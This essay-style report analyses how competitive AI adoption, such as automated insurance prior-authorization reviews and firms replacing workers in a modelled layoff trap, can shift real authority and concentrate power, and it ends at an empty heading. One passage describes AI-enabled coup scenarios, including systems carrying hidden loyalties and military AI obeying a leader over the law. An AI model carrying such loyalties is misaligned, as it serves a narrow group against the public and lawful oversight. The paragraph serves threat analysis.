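# How competition to adopt AI can concentrate power, and how that could be reversed

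## Decision support, authority and the ways power can concentrate

Power concentrates when fewer people or organisations gain a growing share of the ability to get the outcomes they want, even against resistance. Artificial intelligence can contribute to this without anyone planning it. For example, a hospital, bank or ministry might buy software to help its staff make decisions, find that it saves time, and let it decide more and more cases. Each of these choices may be sensible for the organisation that makes it, but together they can move authority from the many people who used to decide to the executives who direct the systems, the companies that supply them and the investors who own them. Researchers disagree about how far this could go, and no single case shows the whole process, though some show the early steps quite well.

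### How an insurer automated its reviews

UnitedHealthcare is one of the three largest insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member. Before they cover certain treatments they require prior authorization: the insurer must first agree that the treatment is medically necessary. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three companies, gives dates for the steps by which UnitedHealthcare brought software into these reviews:

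- In early 2021 the company tested an "auto authorization model". Committee minutes recorded faster handling and also more refusals, which the minutes put down to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.
- In April 2021 a committee approved "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization". Its members heard that the tool cut six to ten minutes from the average review, and that a doctor or nurse would still have to verify the evidence.
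- A January 2022 presentation about naviHealth, the company that managed this care for UnitedHealthcare, described a coordinator using an algorithm called nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient who was still in hospital.
- In December 2022 a working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal, and which of those appeals would succeed.

Most of these steps are easy to defend one at a time. Faster answers are good for patients, missed evidence is worth finding, and a clinician still signs off. Over the same period, UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute care, which includes stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities after hospital, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022.

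The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the software caused the rise. Insurers can also get more refusals by asking human reviewers for them. Humana, another of the three insurers, increased its refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals by 54% between 2020 and 2022 after training sessions for its human reviewers, and the Senate staff could not establish how much it used automation. The staff called the data troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible. The dispute continues. In July 2026, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that large insurers now claim to be easing the burden of prior authorization, and contrasted that claim with recent reports by the health department's inspector general.

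In 2021, UnitedHealthcare's committees approved what was, on paper, decision support: software that ranks, predicts or recommends while a person or body keeps the formal right to decide. Senator Blumenthal (2025), who led the inquiry, noted that the insurers denied that their predictive tools had final authority over refusals. That denial may well be accurate, but a tool can influence decisions without having final authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, and it may lie with whoever supplies the information or the options. A nurse who has a long queue and sees only the evidence that a program has picked out has full formal authority but perhaps little real authority. The Senate staff worried about this even for software that can only approve requests, since clinicians may feel pressure to rubber-stamp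 its recommendations. Determining who has real authority would require knowing how often reviewers overrule the software and what happens to them when they do.

### Why sensible choices can add up badly

Three ideas from economics and game theory explain how a series of defensible decisions can leave everyone worse off.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on others, so the chooser doesn't take it into account. When an insurer wrongly refuses a stay in a nursing facility, the patient bears most of the harm, which doesn't appear in the insurer's accounts. CVS, the third of the large insurers, once planned to reduce its overall volume of prior authorizations. A presentation from March 2022 recorded that the company had "de-prioritized" the plan because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Externalities can eventually affect the chooser too, though. In a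 March 2024 survey, 19% of health systems said they had stopped accepting at least one Medicare Advantage plan in 2023.

Automating decisions also has a less visible externality. An organisation that automates a kind of decision removes some of the people who knew how to make it and could have refused to. Authority in society becomes slightly less widely spread, and the organisation has no reason to take that loss into account. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) was early to argue that separate groups each have reasons to delegate central functions to more capable systems, and that the danger to collective self-government may seem too small to any one group for it to worry about.

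A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. Suppose two insurers are each deciding whether to replace their human reviewers with AI, with made-up profits. If both keep their reviewers, each earns 3. If only one automates, it earns 4 and its rival earns 1. If both automate, each earns 2, because competition removes the savings and both have annoyed their customers. Each insurer does better by automating, whether its rival keeps its reviewers (4 rather than 3) or automates (2 rather than 1). So both automate and earn 2, when they could have earned 3. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint would.

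If automating alone earned 2 instead of 4, each insurer would do best by matching the other. Once both had automated, both would gain by going back together, but neither would gain by going back alone, because it would then earn 1 instead of 2. A bad outcome that persists for this reason is called a coordination failure.

The two situations look the same to an observer, but they need different remedies. In a coordination failure, a credible agreement to act together is enough, since nobody wants to break it afterwards. Where automating is a dominant strategy, every party has a reason to cheat, so cheating has to be penalized.

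### Three places where power can gather

Suppose that many organisations do hand decisions to AI. Who gains? There are at least three different answers.

Executives of large organisations have always had to persuade many people to go along with them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by a careers advice organisation, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI systems do the work, executives need less consent from their staff. They may gain more power if an organisation restricts its most capable systems to a few senior staff for security reasons, which can be a sensible precaution.

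Upstart, an American company, sells AI models that many lenders use to decide on consumer loans. When it went public, Upstart's *Form S-1* (2020) put the share of fully automated loans at about 70%. By February 2026, Upstart (2026) put it at more than 90% and said that more than 100 banks and credit unions used its models and applications. Its website tells lenders that they keep "complete control" over their credit policy. These are all the company's own claims, and they are compatible, because each lender can set its own policy while the same supplier's model assesses loans for about a hundred of them. The figures don't show how often lenders change or reject what the model produces.

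**Owners of AI, relative to workers and citizens.** 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. To the extent that AI replaces that labour, the money goes to whoever owns the systems and the hardware. Workers lose income and the ability to withhold labour that others need.

These kinds of concentration need not occur together. A hospital group that runs a freely available model on its own machines could strengthen its executives without giving any supplier power over it. A small credit union that leaves its lending to an outside model may have weaker executives than before, because the real authority now lies outside the organization. Fierce competition among suppliers could keep them all weak while income still shifts from wages to capital, with the gains going to shareholders of the firms that buy AI. Workers could also gain,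 at least for a time, even under a dominant supplier. 80,000 Hours allows that tasks only humans can do might become the bottleneck and so rise in value.

So the claim that "AI concentrates power" is too vague to test. Evidence about supplier market shares is of little use for judging the effect on wages, and a policy that makes suppliers easy to replace does not help a clerk whose job no longer exists.

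### What counts as extreme concentration

The most careful definition of the worst case comes from Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They start from the sociologist Max Weber, and take power to be an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Extreme AI-driven concentration then has three parts, and all of them must be present:

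1. **Acquisition.** AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire enough power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. Possible routes are better access to software, better access to hardware, or a position from which the actor gains far more than others do from AI that is widely available.
2. **Disempowerment.** The actor's power severely disempowers a majority of people. This could happen through repression, through lost income, through military force, or through control of the information that people rely on.
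3. **Entrenchment.** The result becomes a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Leaders might no longer need boards, officials or soldiers who could turn against them, strikes might lose their force, or a society might depend on systems for which no alternative remains.

Ordinary market concentration, even when severe, does not mean that most people have lost their say over how they live, or that courts, legislatures and rivals can no longer undo it. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These shares are relevant to how companies acquire power, but they do not show that either of those things has happened.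 Walmart, the company with the largest revenue in 80,000 Hours' comparison, has revenue equal to about 0.6% of world GDP.

Medicare Advantage is a smaller example of how power can concentrate while people can still contest it. The three largest insurers enrolled 32% of its members in 2008 and 58% in 2023. But traditional Medicare still exists, and a Senate subcommittee was able to obtain the companies' internal documents and publish what it found.

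The definition's wording fits poorly with unplanned concentrations of power. Stead and Hobbs write that an actor needs to "use" its power to disempower a majority, and they describe entrenchment as the work of actors "weaponising" it, which suggests that someone intends the outcome. But several of the mechanisms they list, such as automation displacing wages or a society coming to depend on a technology, can operate without anyone intending it. It seems best to read the definition as describing an end state, and to leave open whether anybody aimed at it.

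### Concentration that nobody planned

A small group could deliberately concentrate power through an AI-enabled coup, and 80,000 Hours describes several versions. A head of state might have military AI systems trained to obey him rather than the law. A company might build hidden loyalties into systems that governments later deploy, or a hostile group might hack an automated army. In each version, AI lets the group act without recruiting thousands of people who might refuse.

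This differs from concentration through adoption in intent, which is easy to confuse with speed. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, research notes posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests judging intent by whether it is a good model of events to imagine some actor consciously trying to bring the concentration about. Politicians who spend ten years dismantling a democracy meet that test. A rush to deploy extremely persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it might upend a society within months without anyone intending the result. The notes treat intent as a spectrum, with most real scenarios likely to combine deliberate and unintended concentration.

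Companies can also concentrate power unintentionally when their motives aren't innocent. The Senate staff accused the Medicare Advantage insurers of intentionally targeting costly care to save money. If that is right, the companies intended the refusals, but they may not have intended to change who holds authority over medical decisions.

The two routes can reinforce each other. A government that has automated most of its work to save money has fewer officials who could obstruct an illegal order, so careless adoption can make a coup easier. But the two routes need different remedies. Auditing a model for hidden loyalties is a good defence against a plot, but it doesn't change an insurer's incentive to speed up reviews.

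The present debate took shape in 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, and *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argued that people could lose control of institutions without a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examined deliberate seizures of power. Hadshar, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours overview of extreme power concentration, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that gradual dynamics could be just as dangerous as power grabs. The forum post announcing the overview, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on how to think about the subject.

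### The chain of claims

The case for worrying about unplanned concentration rests on several separate claims, and any of them could turn out to be false.

1. **Organisations adopt AI under pressure even where joint restraint would serve them better.** This fails if adoption simply makes most parties better off, or if holding back costs little. Distrust of unreliable systems might also slow adoption by itself.
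2. **Advice turns into authority.** This fails if the people who keep the formal right to decide go on using it, and overrule the software when it is wrong.
3. **Adopters become dependent on their suppliers**, because they need an input that they can't easily get elsewhere. This fails if changing supplier stays cheap.
4. **Many organisations end up following the same system**, so that one model's errors, or one owner's preferences, reach all of them at once. This fails if organisations use models that differ in the ways that matter, or adapt a shared model heavily.
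5. **Governments that live on income from AI listen less to their people**, as some political scientists say of states that live on oil. This fails if the theory is wrong about oil states, or if AI income differs from oil income in some important way.
6. **Policy can prevent or reverse the result.** This fails if the measures that would work are ones that no single country or company can afford to take alone, or if those who have gained power can block them.

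If one claim fails, that rules out some outcomes but not others. If suppliers prove easy to replace, executives could still gain at the expense of their staff, and owners at the expense of workers. If officials and clinicians keep real authority, a supplier could still grow rich from selling them advice. The extreme case, in Stead and Hobbs's sense, requires both acquisition and disempowerment, followed by the failure of every means of undoing them.

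## Why organisations adopt AI when all might gain from restraint

Competition might push organisations to adopt AI even when all of them would do better to hold back together. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models mathematically how this could happen among firms that replace workers with AI. A firm that lays someone off keeps all of the savings, but because workers are also customers, that person then has less to spend at every firm in the market. The firms in the model still lay workers off, even though they fully foresee the consequences.

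### How the model works

Picture a market with N identical firms. Each firm starts with people doing all of its tasks and chooses a share, *a*, to hand to AI. One worker does each task, so *a* is also the share of its workforce that the firm lays off. Three other quantities matter:

- *s* is the cost saving per automated task: the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- *ℓ* is the demand loss per automated task: the sales that the whole market loses when a firm lays off one worker. Laid-off workers recover part of their wages through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend only part of their income in this market. So *ℓ* is the wage, times the share of it that laid-off workers don't recover, times the share of income that workers spend in the market.
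- *k* is friction. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task costs more to automate than the last. Averaged over all of a firm's tasks, this cost comes to (k/2)·a².

The firms all sell at the same price and split the market's revenue equally. Compared with a world without automation, a firm's profit per task therefore changes by

s·a − ℓ·ā − (k/2)·a²

where *ā* is the average automation rate across all N firms. The firm's own choice determines the saving and the friction, but everyone's choices together determine the loss of sales.

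Suppose that a firm is considering whether to automate one more task. It would save *s* and pay *ka* in friction. The market would lose *ℓ* in sales, but the firm would lose only *ℓ*/N, because the other firms bear the rest. It keeps automating until the next task no longer pays, which happens when s − ℓ/N − ka = 0. So each firm chooses

a = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms could instead agree on one rate that maximised their total profit, they would have to count the whole of *ℓ*, since there would be nobody left to bear the rest. They would choose

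a = (s − ℓ)/k

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

These formulas apply when both rates lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise firms may automate nothing, or everything.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, each firm's best rate of automation is a dominant strategy, meaning that it doesn't depend on what rivals choose. A firm therefore gains nothing by predicting what its rivals will do or by warning them about the consequences, and a voluntary agreement to automate less wouldn't hold. Of the six policies tested, only a tax on automated tasks completely closes the gap between the rate firms choose and the rate that would be best for them collectively.

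### A worked example

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so *s* is 0.7. Suppose also that laid-off workers recover 30% of their wages and that workers spend half of their income in this market. Then *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.35. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these values as an illustration. Let *k* be 1 and the number of firms be ten.

For each firm, automating a task saves 0.7 before friction and costs only 0.035 in lost sales of its own. It automates 66.5% of its tasks. Together, the ten firms would do best at 35%. The following table gives the change in one firm's profit per task, depending on what it does and what the other nine do:

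| | The other nine restrain (35%) | The other nine automate (66.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm restrains (35%)** | 0.061 | −0.038 |
| **This firm automates (66.5%)** | 0.111 | 0.012 |

For example, when one firm automates alone, the average rate across the market is 38.15%, so the firm's profit changes by 0.7 × 0.665 − 0.35 × 0.3815 − 0.5 × 0.665², or about 0.111. The four results have the same order as the made-up profits of the two insurers deciding whether to replace their reviewers. Automating more adds about 0.05 to a firm's profit whatever its rivals do, so all the firms do it and lose about four-fifths of the gain they could have had.

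The firms still end up slightly better off than if AI had never arrived (0.012 rather than zero), but they could end up worse off. Suppose there were no friction, and each automated task saved 0.7 but cost the market 0.8 in sales. Each of ten firms would lose only 0.08 in sales for each task it automated, so it would automate everything, and all ten would end up 0.1 per task worse off than before.

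"Restraint" here means the firms' joint optimum, the level of automation that maximises their combined profits. Workers' total income still falls by about 25% at that level, compared with about 47% when every firm follows its own interest. A government that also cared about workers would want even less automation than this.

### Why competition widens the gap

A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales from its automation, so it automates the joint optimum, which is 35% of tasks in the example. Each additional competitor reduces the share of that loss a firm bears. Two firms would automate 52.5% of their tasks, three about 58%, and a very large number 70%, twice the joint optimum. Most of the increase comes with the first few competitors, so merging ten firms into three would not help much.

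Economists usually expect competition to make firms serve their customers better, so this result is surprising. It also creates a dilemma for anyone worried about concentrated power, because the market structure that removes the incentive to automate too much is monopoly. The basic model leaves out the usual harm from monopoly, since output is fixed and the monopolist cannot raise prices by producing less.

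Better AI doesn't solve the problem either. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, when AI produces more per task than a person, each firm also automates to take customers from its rivals. Since all of them do this, none gains market share, and the gap grows.

### Objections to the model

**New jobs.** The gap depends on how much of their income laid-off workers recover. If they find equally well-paid work, *ℓ* is zero and so is the gap. If they find better-paid work, the effect reverses and firms automate too little, because each firm gets only a small part of the extra spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this and note that building data centres and power supplies is creating skilled jobs. But they argue that displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings in the past. Gies College of Business (2026) cites a similar Goldman Sachs finding that workers who lose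 jobs to technology take longer to find new ones and accept lower pay.

More encouraging evidence comes from *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), which linked AI spending to employment records at 21,559 American firms. Those that spent most on AI increased their employment by roughly 10% after adopting it, while light users saw no significant change. Two of the three authors work for Ramp, the payments company that supplied the spending data. More importantly, a firm can grow by taking business from rivals that then shrink, so growth among adopters doesn't show what happens to workers as a whole.

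The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the market, but relaxing this assumption changes the result only slightly. If owners spent half of their profits in the market, the ten firms in the example would behave as though there were 5.5 of them, and would automate about 64% of their tasks instead of 66.5%. The joint optimum would stay at 35%. A better objection might be that the model leaves out investment, since owners invest much of what they don't consume, and this also creates demand for products. The model also has no central bank, which in reality could cut interest rates when spending falls.

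It seems unrealistic to assume that workers spend half of their income in the market where they work. An insurer's staff, for example, spend little of their pay on insurance. If the share were 5%, the ten firms would automate about 70% of tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 66.5%, so the gap would shrink to about three percentage points. The rest of the lost spending would hurt firms in other markets. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see this as a reason to think that the real problem is larger than in their model, and for the economy as a whole they may be right. But it also means that ten competitors could gain little from restraint unless nearly all other employers joined them.

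Output is fixed in the basic model, so when spending falls, prices fall too. Anyone whose income hasn't fallen can therefore buy more. In its discussion of more productive AI, the paper acknowledges that its measure of welfare misses this kind of gain. This omission weakens its claim that workers and owners both lose, at least for workers who keep their jobs.

**Wages.** In the model, falling wages slow automation because cheaper workers are less tempting to replace. They don't correct the problem, though, since each firm still ignores most of the sales that its rivals lose when it automates. Firms stop automating only once the remaining workers earn little more than the AI costs to run.

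The firms in the model choose how much to automate only once, and simultaneously. Real firms deal with each other repeatedly, so they could punish a rival that automates too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that firms can't observe each other's automation and that automation is hard to undo. The first point is less convincing for companies that announce their AI layoffs, but the second seems right.

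The paper concludes that its simplifications mostly understate the danger. That seems too strong, given how much depends on new jobs, prices and the share of income that workers spend in the market. The model does establish the narrower point that foresight and good communication are not enough to stop firms from automating too much when the losses fall mostly on others.

### Lost sales and lost authority

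The external cost in this model is lost demand. Nobody in it loses authority, except in the sense that workers lose their jobs. An organisation that hands its decisions to an outside supplier may harm others in a different way, by strengthening the supplier. The supplier gains income and experience, and rival suppliers lose a customer, so every other organisation then bargains with that supplier from a weaker position.

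The same kind of trap could arise here. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are N = 20 organisations. An organisation earns b = 5 by adopting a supplier's AI, but with each adoption every organisation, including the adopter, loses e = 1 in bargaining power.

An organisation that adopts gains 5 and loses 1, so it is 4 better off whatever the others do. All 20 therefore adopt. Each gains 5 and loses 20, ending at −15, whereas each would have ended at zero if none had adopted. An organisation that refused while the other 19 adopted would do even worse, ending at −19.

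The trap requires *b* to lie between *e* and N*e*, or between 1 and 20 here. If *b* is less than *e*, nobody adopts. If *b* exceeds N*e*, all adopt and are better off for it. With *b* = 25, for example, each of the 20 ends at +5, because it gains more from adopting than it loses in bargaining power. That outcome could still be bad for patients, customers or citizens, whom the calculation leaves out.

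In this example, when three organisations have adopted AI, each is at +2 and the other 17 are at −3. Asking these early adopters whether AI has been good for them would give a misleading answer, because their gain comes partly at the expense of organisations that haven't adopted yet.

An organisation can estimate *b*, at least roughly, from its own accounts, but *e* is much harder to estimate. If many suppliers compete fiercely, *e* could be close to zero. It could stay small for years, then rise sharply when the last good alternative disappears. By then, staying with the supplier may have become a coordination failure.

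### Who has adopted AI, and what they have gained

If competition forces firms to adopt AI, adoption should spread quickly from the leaders to everyone else. The American evidence is mixed. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. Use rose among firms with 20 or more employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. By August, the rate still ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*.

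This series is difficult to extend backwards because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption on the older question grew 68% in the year to September 2025. But adoption has not risen steadily. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, which weighted the same survey by employment, found a slight recent fall, to 11%, and a sharp one among the largest firms. Firms have predicted their own use fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use had matched this by the end of June.

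So four-fifths of American businesses are not regular users, although that figure counts every business equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* put use at 32% in the winter of 2025–26 when businesses were weighted by employment. The pattern across firms doesn't fit the layoff model especially well either. The model's gap is largest in markets with many competitors, but in May 2026 only about 14% of retailers used AI, compared with 39.7% of businesses in the information sector. This suggests that what AI can do for a business matters more at present than how many rivals the business has. It doesn't refute the model, though, since AI may save retailers less or cost them more to install.

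Unlike the firms in the model, most firms that use AI have not replaced people with it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on a special set of Census questions that about 117,000 businesses answered. Among the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. Of those that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. The response rate was about 10%, so firms with strong views on AI may be over-represented.

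Large companies are expanding their use of AI quickly, but reports that it adds to profit have not become more common. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves), up from 27% a year earlier. Smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Across all organisations, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to operating profit, about the same as the year before, yet 60% expected their organisations to spend more on AI in the next year.

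An international survey found even less effect. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, published the survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese trade press report, 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

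Rising investment and McKinsey's profit figure don't establish that firms are in the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest evidence for their model would be profits that fall during mass layoffs, but McKinsey reports the share of respondents who see any contribution to profit from AI, not the level of profit. A manager in the worked example could truthfully say that AI had raised profits, because the firm would be worse off without it, or that it had made almost no difference, compared with profits before AI arrived. The survey result could also mean that AI takes years to pay off, or that many projects are failing.

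The layoffs are also too small so far to show the effect. Only 14% of McKinsey's respondents from organisations using AI said it had contributed to a decline in their workforce over the past year, whereas 32% had expected one a year earlier. For the coming year 39% expect one, but this group has overestimated before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves say that displacement isn't yet large enough for the effect to be visible, and they present their model as identifying a vulnerability.

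### A company that told its engineers to double their output

Surveys rely on what managers believe. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has better data, from one mid-sized maker of business software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. He measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

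By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier average of 21.2. AI did not cause all of this increase. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI with the output of coworkers in the same months. Its preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. This estimate is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and because two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were not clearly distinguishable from zero.

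The order itself had little immediate effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, but most of the increase came from months of practice. Still, most developers took up Claude Code, the main tool, in the wave of adoption that followed the order, so pressure from above probably mattered by getting people to start.

The developers don't seem to have inflated the gain by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request nearly doubled in size. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues could not measure what the extra code was worth to the company or its customers. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and its spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company was a favourable case, with unlimited tool budgets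 and many new projects, and He and colleagues suggest treating their estimates as an upper bound.

The target also left out the effect on code review. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. Merged code was no more likely to be reversed later, so quality may not have suffered, though this is a crude test. The company set out to write code faster and ended up moving much of the checking to software as well, which matters for who holds power.

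### Pressure, imitation, experiment and real benefit

The software company shows that AI can bring a real increase in output, and 80% of McKinsey's respondents say it has made them personally more productive. Some people adopt AI simply because it helps them.

Much of the remaining adoption looks more like experimentation than an arms race. In a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, 19% of workers said employees' own exploration had mostly driven adoption where they worked, while only 11% credited direction from the organisation, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's training programme. It found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. Among the users,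 84% had made no change to their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them.

Pressure to adopt AI is easier to find inside large companies, though it comes from executives. He and colleagues mention that Shopify, which runs software for online shops, made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt it. Staff may therefore have little choice, but these cases don't show whether the executives were responding to competitors, to investors or to their own enthusiasm.

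PYMNTS's small-business survey, *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, reports something close to the external cost in the layoff model. Frequent users estimated that they saved the equivalent of 16% of revenue by using AI instead of paying for outside help, but lost 7% of revenue because their own customers were doing the same. These firms think they have come out ahead, which would mean that they are not in a trap. But the survey doesn't show whether small businesses as a group gained, because some of the lost sales will have fallen on firms that use AI less. The figures are also the owners' guesses.

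Imitation is easy to confuse with competitive pressure, since in both cases a firm adopts AI because others have. A firm under competitive pressure would lose by holding back, whereas an imitator might do better without AI. The imitator adopts it because it takes other firms' choices as a sign that AI is profitable, or because its managers would be embarrassed to have missed it. Announcements by well-known companies could encourage this. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its workforce in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Gies College of Business instead attributes such layoffs to overhiring during the pandemic, and says that AI has given companies "air cover" for cuts they would have made anyway. If that is right, a company that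 copies them is relying more on what other firms say about AI than on what AI has done for them.

The evidence for imitation is indirect, though. Companies following a fashion could increase their spending without a visible effect on profit, but so could companies learning to use something valuable. It would help to know what firms do after a disappointing year. A firm that copied its rivals by mistake can stop on its own once it sees that AI doesn't pay, so better information might be enough to fix the problem. But a firm in the layoff trap could have equally disappointing accounts and still be right to continue, because in the worked example, its profit would fall from 0.012 to −0.038 if it alone went back to 35%.

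## How advice becomes authority

When an organisation adopts AI, the same people can keep making every formal decision while real authority passes to the software that prepares those decisions. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this, but there is less direct evidence, and some of it suggests otherwise.

### From a recommendation to a decision

Suppose a bank buys an AI system to help a loan officer with applications from small businesses. At first, the system approves the routine applications and sends her the unusual ones. She decides every case she sees, but the sorting rule determines which applications are approved without her review.

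The bank then has the system list responses to each application, such as approving it, refusing it or asking for collateral. The officer could think of others, such as a smaller loan for a trial period, but she has a long queue and usually picks from the list. Later, the system also ranks the responses and writes a paragraph of reasons for the top one. Most of what she knows about the applicant now comes from that paragraph. Finally, the bank makes the top-ranked response the default, and she can accept it with one click but has to write an explanation if she overrules it.

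Her job description hasn't changed, and each step saved time. Yet her review has gradually turned into approval.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) explains why recent AI makes it easier for advice to become authority. A prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will default, is one input to a decision that somebody still has to make. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can propose an action and give plausible reasons for it, so a busy manager only has to agree.

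Software can also influence decisions before anyone asks it for a recommendation. Many companies use AI to search their internal documents and find colleagues with relevant expertise. *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access* (Gausen, Mitra and Lindley, 2024) describes how such a system might treat the number of documents someone has written as a sign of expertise, or present a draft without saying it is one. The paper draws its list of risks from earlier research and two workshops with the researchers' colleagues, so it doesn't measure how often they occur.

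A human check at the end helps only if the reviewer can disagree. The loan officer has the expertise and authority to do so, but not the time. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends making people responsible for oversight only when they have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

### Why managers approve what they haven't checked

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard explanation of why people who may overrule their subordinates often don't. In its model, a manager has the formal right to choose a project, and a subordinate investigates the options and proposes one. If the manager has learned the facts herself, she picks the project she prefers. If she hasn't, she approves the proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. The subordinate then has real authority without the formal right to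 decide.

How much should the manager check? Let *E* be the probability that she learns the facts, *e* the probability that her adviser does, and *B* the value to her of her preferred project. Let *α* be the probability that they both prefer the same project, and suppose that the adviser's choice is worth nothing to her when they don't. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of checking

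Checking a little more therefore gains her (1 − αe)·B, which shrinks as the adviser becomes better informed and as their preferences converge.

For example, let *B* be 1, let *α* be 0.8 and let checking cost E²/2, so that her best choice is E = 1 − 0.8e. The following table shows what happens when a well-informed adviser replaces a mediocre one:

| | Adviser knows the facts 50% of the time | Adviser knows the facts 95% of the time |
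|---|---|---|
| Manager knows the facts | 60% | 24% |
| Adviser's proposal settles the matter | 20% | 72% |
| Adviser's proposal prevails and is not what she would have chosen | 4% | 14% |
| Manager's expected payoff | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The manager gives up most of her control and is better off. So managers who approve advice without checking it aren't necessarily lazy, and telling them to be more careful may not change much.

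In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate has more real authority when the manager has too many people to supervise or too little time before a decision is due. The same is true when several superiors share the benefit of stepping in, so that none of them finds it worth the trouble. Overload isn't necessarily bad management, since in a sense even the best-designed organisation in the model always has some.

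Software has no career to advance, but its proposals can still differ from what the organisation wants because of how its supplier trained it. It also doesn't become discouraged, whereas a human subordinate investigates less when his manager keeps overruling him. In the model, a manager may therefore want to give him the formal right to decide, but she has no such reason to give it to software. This might be why real authority can move to software while the organisation chart stays the same.

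The model also suggests two defences. A manager can start investigating before the proposal arrives, because if she waits, she may only have time to accept it. She can also refuse to approve a proposal until she has evidence that rules out the harmful options. But this works only if she can verify the evidence easily, and a language model's well-written reasons may be no easier to verify than its recommendation.

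### How people respond to AI advice

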